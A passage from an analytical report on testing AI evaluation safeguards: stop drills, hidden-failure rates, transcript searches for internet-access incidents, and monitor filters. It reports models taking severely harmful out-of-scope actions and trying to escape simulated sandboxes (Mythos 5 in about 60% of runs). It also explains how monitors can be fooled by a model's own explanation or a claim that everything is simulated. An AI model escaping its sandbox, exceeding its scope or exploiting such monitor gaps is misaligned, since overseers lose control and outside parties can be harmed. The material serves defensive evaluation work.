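Misconfigurations cause a similar problem. Suppose the 300 drills consist of 30 in each of ten harness configurations. If a configuration's stop command either always works or never does, 29 of each 30 drills add no information, and the evaluator has only ten useful results. Ten successes give an upper bound of 26% on the share of configurations with a broken command. For this kind of fault, one drill in every new configuration is far more informative than hundreds in an old one. Repeated drills are better for faults that appear only occasionally, such as a stop command that fails when it arrives during a long tool call.

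### Faults that stay hidden between checks

A safeguard that worked at its last check may have failed since. Let λ be the rate of hidden failures per year and *T* the time between checks in years. After a time *t*, the chance that the safeguard has already failed is about λ*t*, as long as this is small. It rises steadily from zero just after a check to λ*T* just before the next one, so a demand that arrives at a random moment meets a failed safeguard with an average probability of about

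λ*T*/2.

If a safeguard has one hidden failure in fifty years (λ = 0.02) and is checked yearly, it is out of action 1% of the time on average. If staff also bypass it 1% of the time, about 88 hours a year, the total time without it roughly doubles.

| Checks | Bypass | Average chance of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | None | 1% |
| Yearly | 1% of the time | 2% |
| Monthly | None | 0.08% |
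| Monthly | 1% of the time | 1.1% |

More frequent checks don't reduce the downtime caused by bypasses, which is one reason the process industries limit how long a bypass may last. Frequent checks can also add downtime if each one takes the safeguard out of service. If a check takes an hour, the safeguard in this example is unavailable about 0.2% of the time with monthly checks and 0.6% with weekly checks, which take up 52 hours a year.

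The yearly rate suits a valve that slowly corrodes, but software mostly breaks when someone changes it, so evaluators should count changes instead of years. Suppose each change to a harness has a 1 in 1,000 chance of silently breaking the stop command, and the team makes 200 changes between checks. By the next check, there is an 18% chance that the command is broken. Averaged over the whole period, the chance is about 9%. These numbers are invented, and no published figures exist for real harnesses, but the example shows why Lu ties new checks to changes in configuration and why Anthropic wants partners to verify isolation before every evaluation.

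The formula also assumes that each check finds the fault and someone repairs it at once. Under those assumptions and at the average rate of exchanges, a monthly trigger message on Anthropic's feedback platforms would have exposed the missing classifiers after about 12 million exchanges instead of 133 million.

### Searching old transcripts

If nobody checks a safeguard in time, the evaluator has to search old records for the consequences. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six harmful ones. Before that, it had monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

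A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would probably have missed all six harmful ones. The chance of missing them all in a random sample of *n* runs is about (1 − *n*/141,006)⁶, which is 96% for 1,000 runs. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers would need to read about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total.

Four of the six runs belonged to a single incident, so a sample of 55,000 would still have had only about a 13% chance of including at least one run from each of the three incidents. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful run they read. If they missed half of them, a 95% chance of finding one would require about 111,000 runs. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find something this rare, although it works well for estimating how often common events happen.

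A directed search finds rare cases more efficiently if it covers the right data. Anthropic's July search, conducted with AI agents, overlooked a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, including the January incident. Reviewing the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have uncovered that incident. Similarly, trigger messages won't reach a platform that nobody has listed.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

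Finding four out of four known incidents is encouraging, but the search could still miss many others. A search with only a 47% chance of detecting each such incident would still find all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search, so they are an easier test than unknown incidents. For a stronger check, someone outside the search team could hide altered transcripts of different kinds of break-in among the real ones and count how many the search finds.

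The first stage can miss a run that reaches the internet without leaving a public address in its transcript, for example if a background program makes the connection and the harness never logs it. In the second stage, Claude may accept the model's own explanation, as Anthropic's offline monitor did with Mythos 5. That monitor would have caught the research model's incident, but probably only because the model noticed and described the harm it had caused. The tool calls and their results did not trigger the monitor.

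Filters that remove false alarms can also remove real ones. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Claude has a second stage that reduces false alarms about 185-fold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that in two cases this stage also discarded most of the true alarms. He considers this tolerable if the losses are random, which is right for long incidents. If an attack raises 20 alarms and the filter drops each one independently with a probability of 60%, at least one almost certainly survives. But if the filter drops them all for the same reason, such as a claim that everything is simulated, the monitoring misses the whole incident.

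The search of the contractor exchanges had a weakness of this kind. Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which contractors try to get dangerous answers so that the company can fix the problem. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Yet Anthropic acknowledges that a vendor could probably have hired a malicious person for a red-teaming role, which would have put that person's conversations in the group that staff mostly did not read. Finding no misuse in a sample of 30 is compatible with up to about 34 bad transcripts among the 378. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but it believes that other,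 similar gaps are now more likely to exist.

### An exercise with no solution

Connection attempts and stop drills don't test the model's own safeguard, its training to stop harmful work. Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope, but it has now added one to its standard pre-release tests. The exercise is deliberately misconfigured so that the model can find the flag only by going outside the stated scope on a simulated internet.

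This replica in effect tests whether the model is willing to give up. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in it far more often than Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did. The two-point gap between the newer models over 150 runs could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic added two related scenarios. In one, models receive software and data tasks that they can't complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The problem with Mythos 5 therefore extended beyond hacking exercises. The other is a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, which no released model carried out.

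That last result would be hard to interpret alone because, as with Hossain and Mahmud's six hostile pages, the scenario might not elicit bad behavior from any model. But Anthropic also ran it on a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in ways that encourage cheating, and this version attacked in 38% of runs. The scenario can therefore detect a model willing to attack, which makes the zeros for the released models more informative.

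The rates are a weaker guide to ordinary use because nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission. Anthropic expects its tests still have other gaps like the one this exercise fills.

Evaluators could learn more from the same exercise by running it with the outer safeguards on. A model that goes out of scope on a simulated internet gives the monitor, the outside stop and the person on call a realistic test without putting anyone at risk. A scripted drill can show that an alert reaches the engineer's phone, but this exercise would also show whether the monitor recognises an unscripted violation after hours of legitimate hacking, while the model argues that none of it is real.
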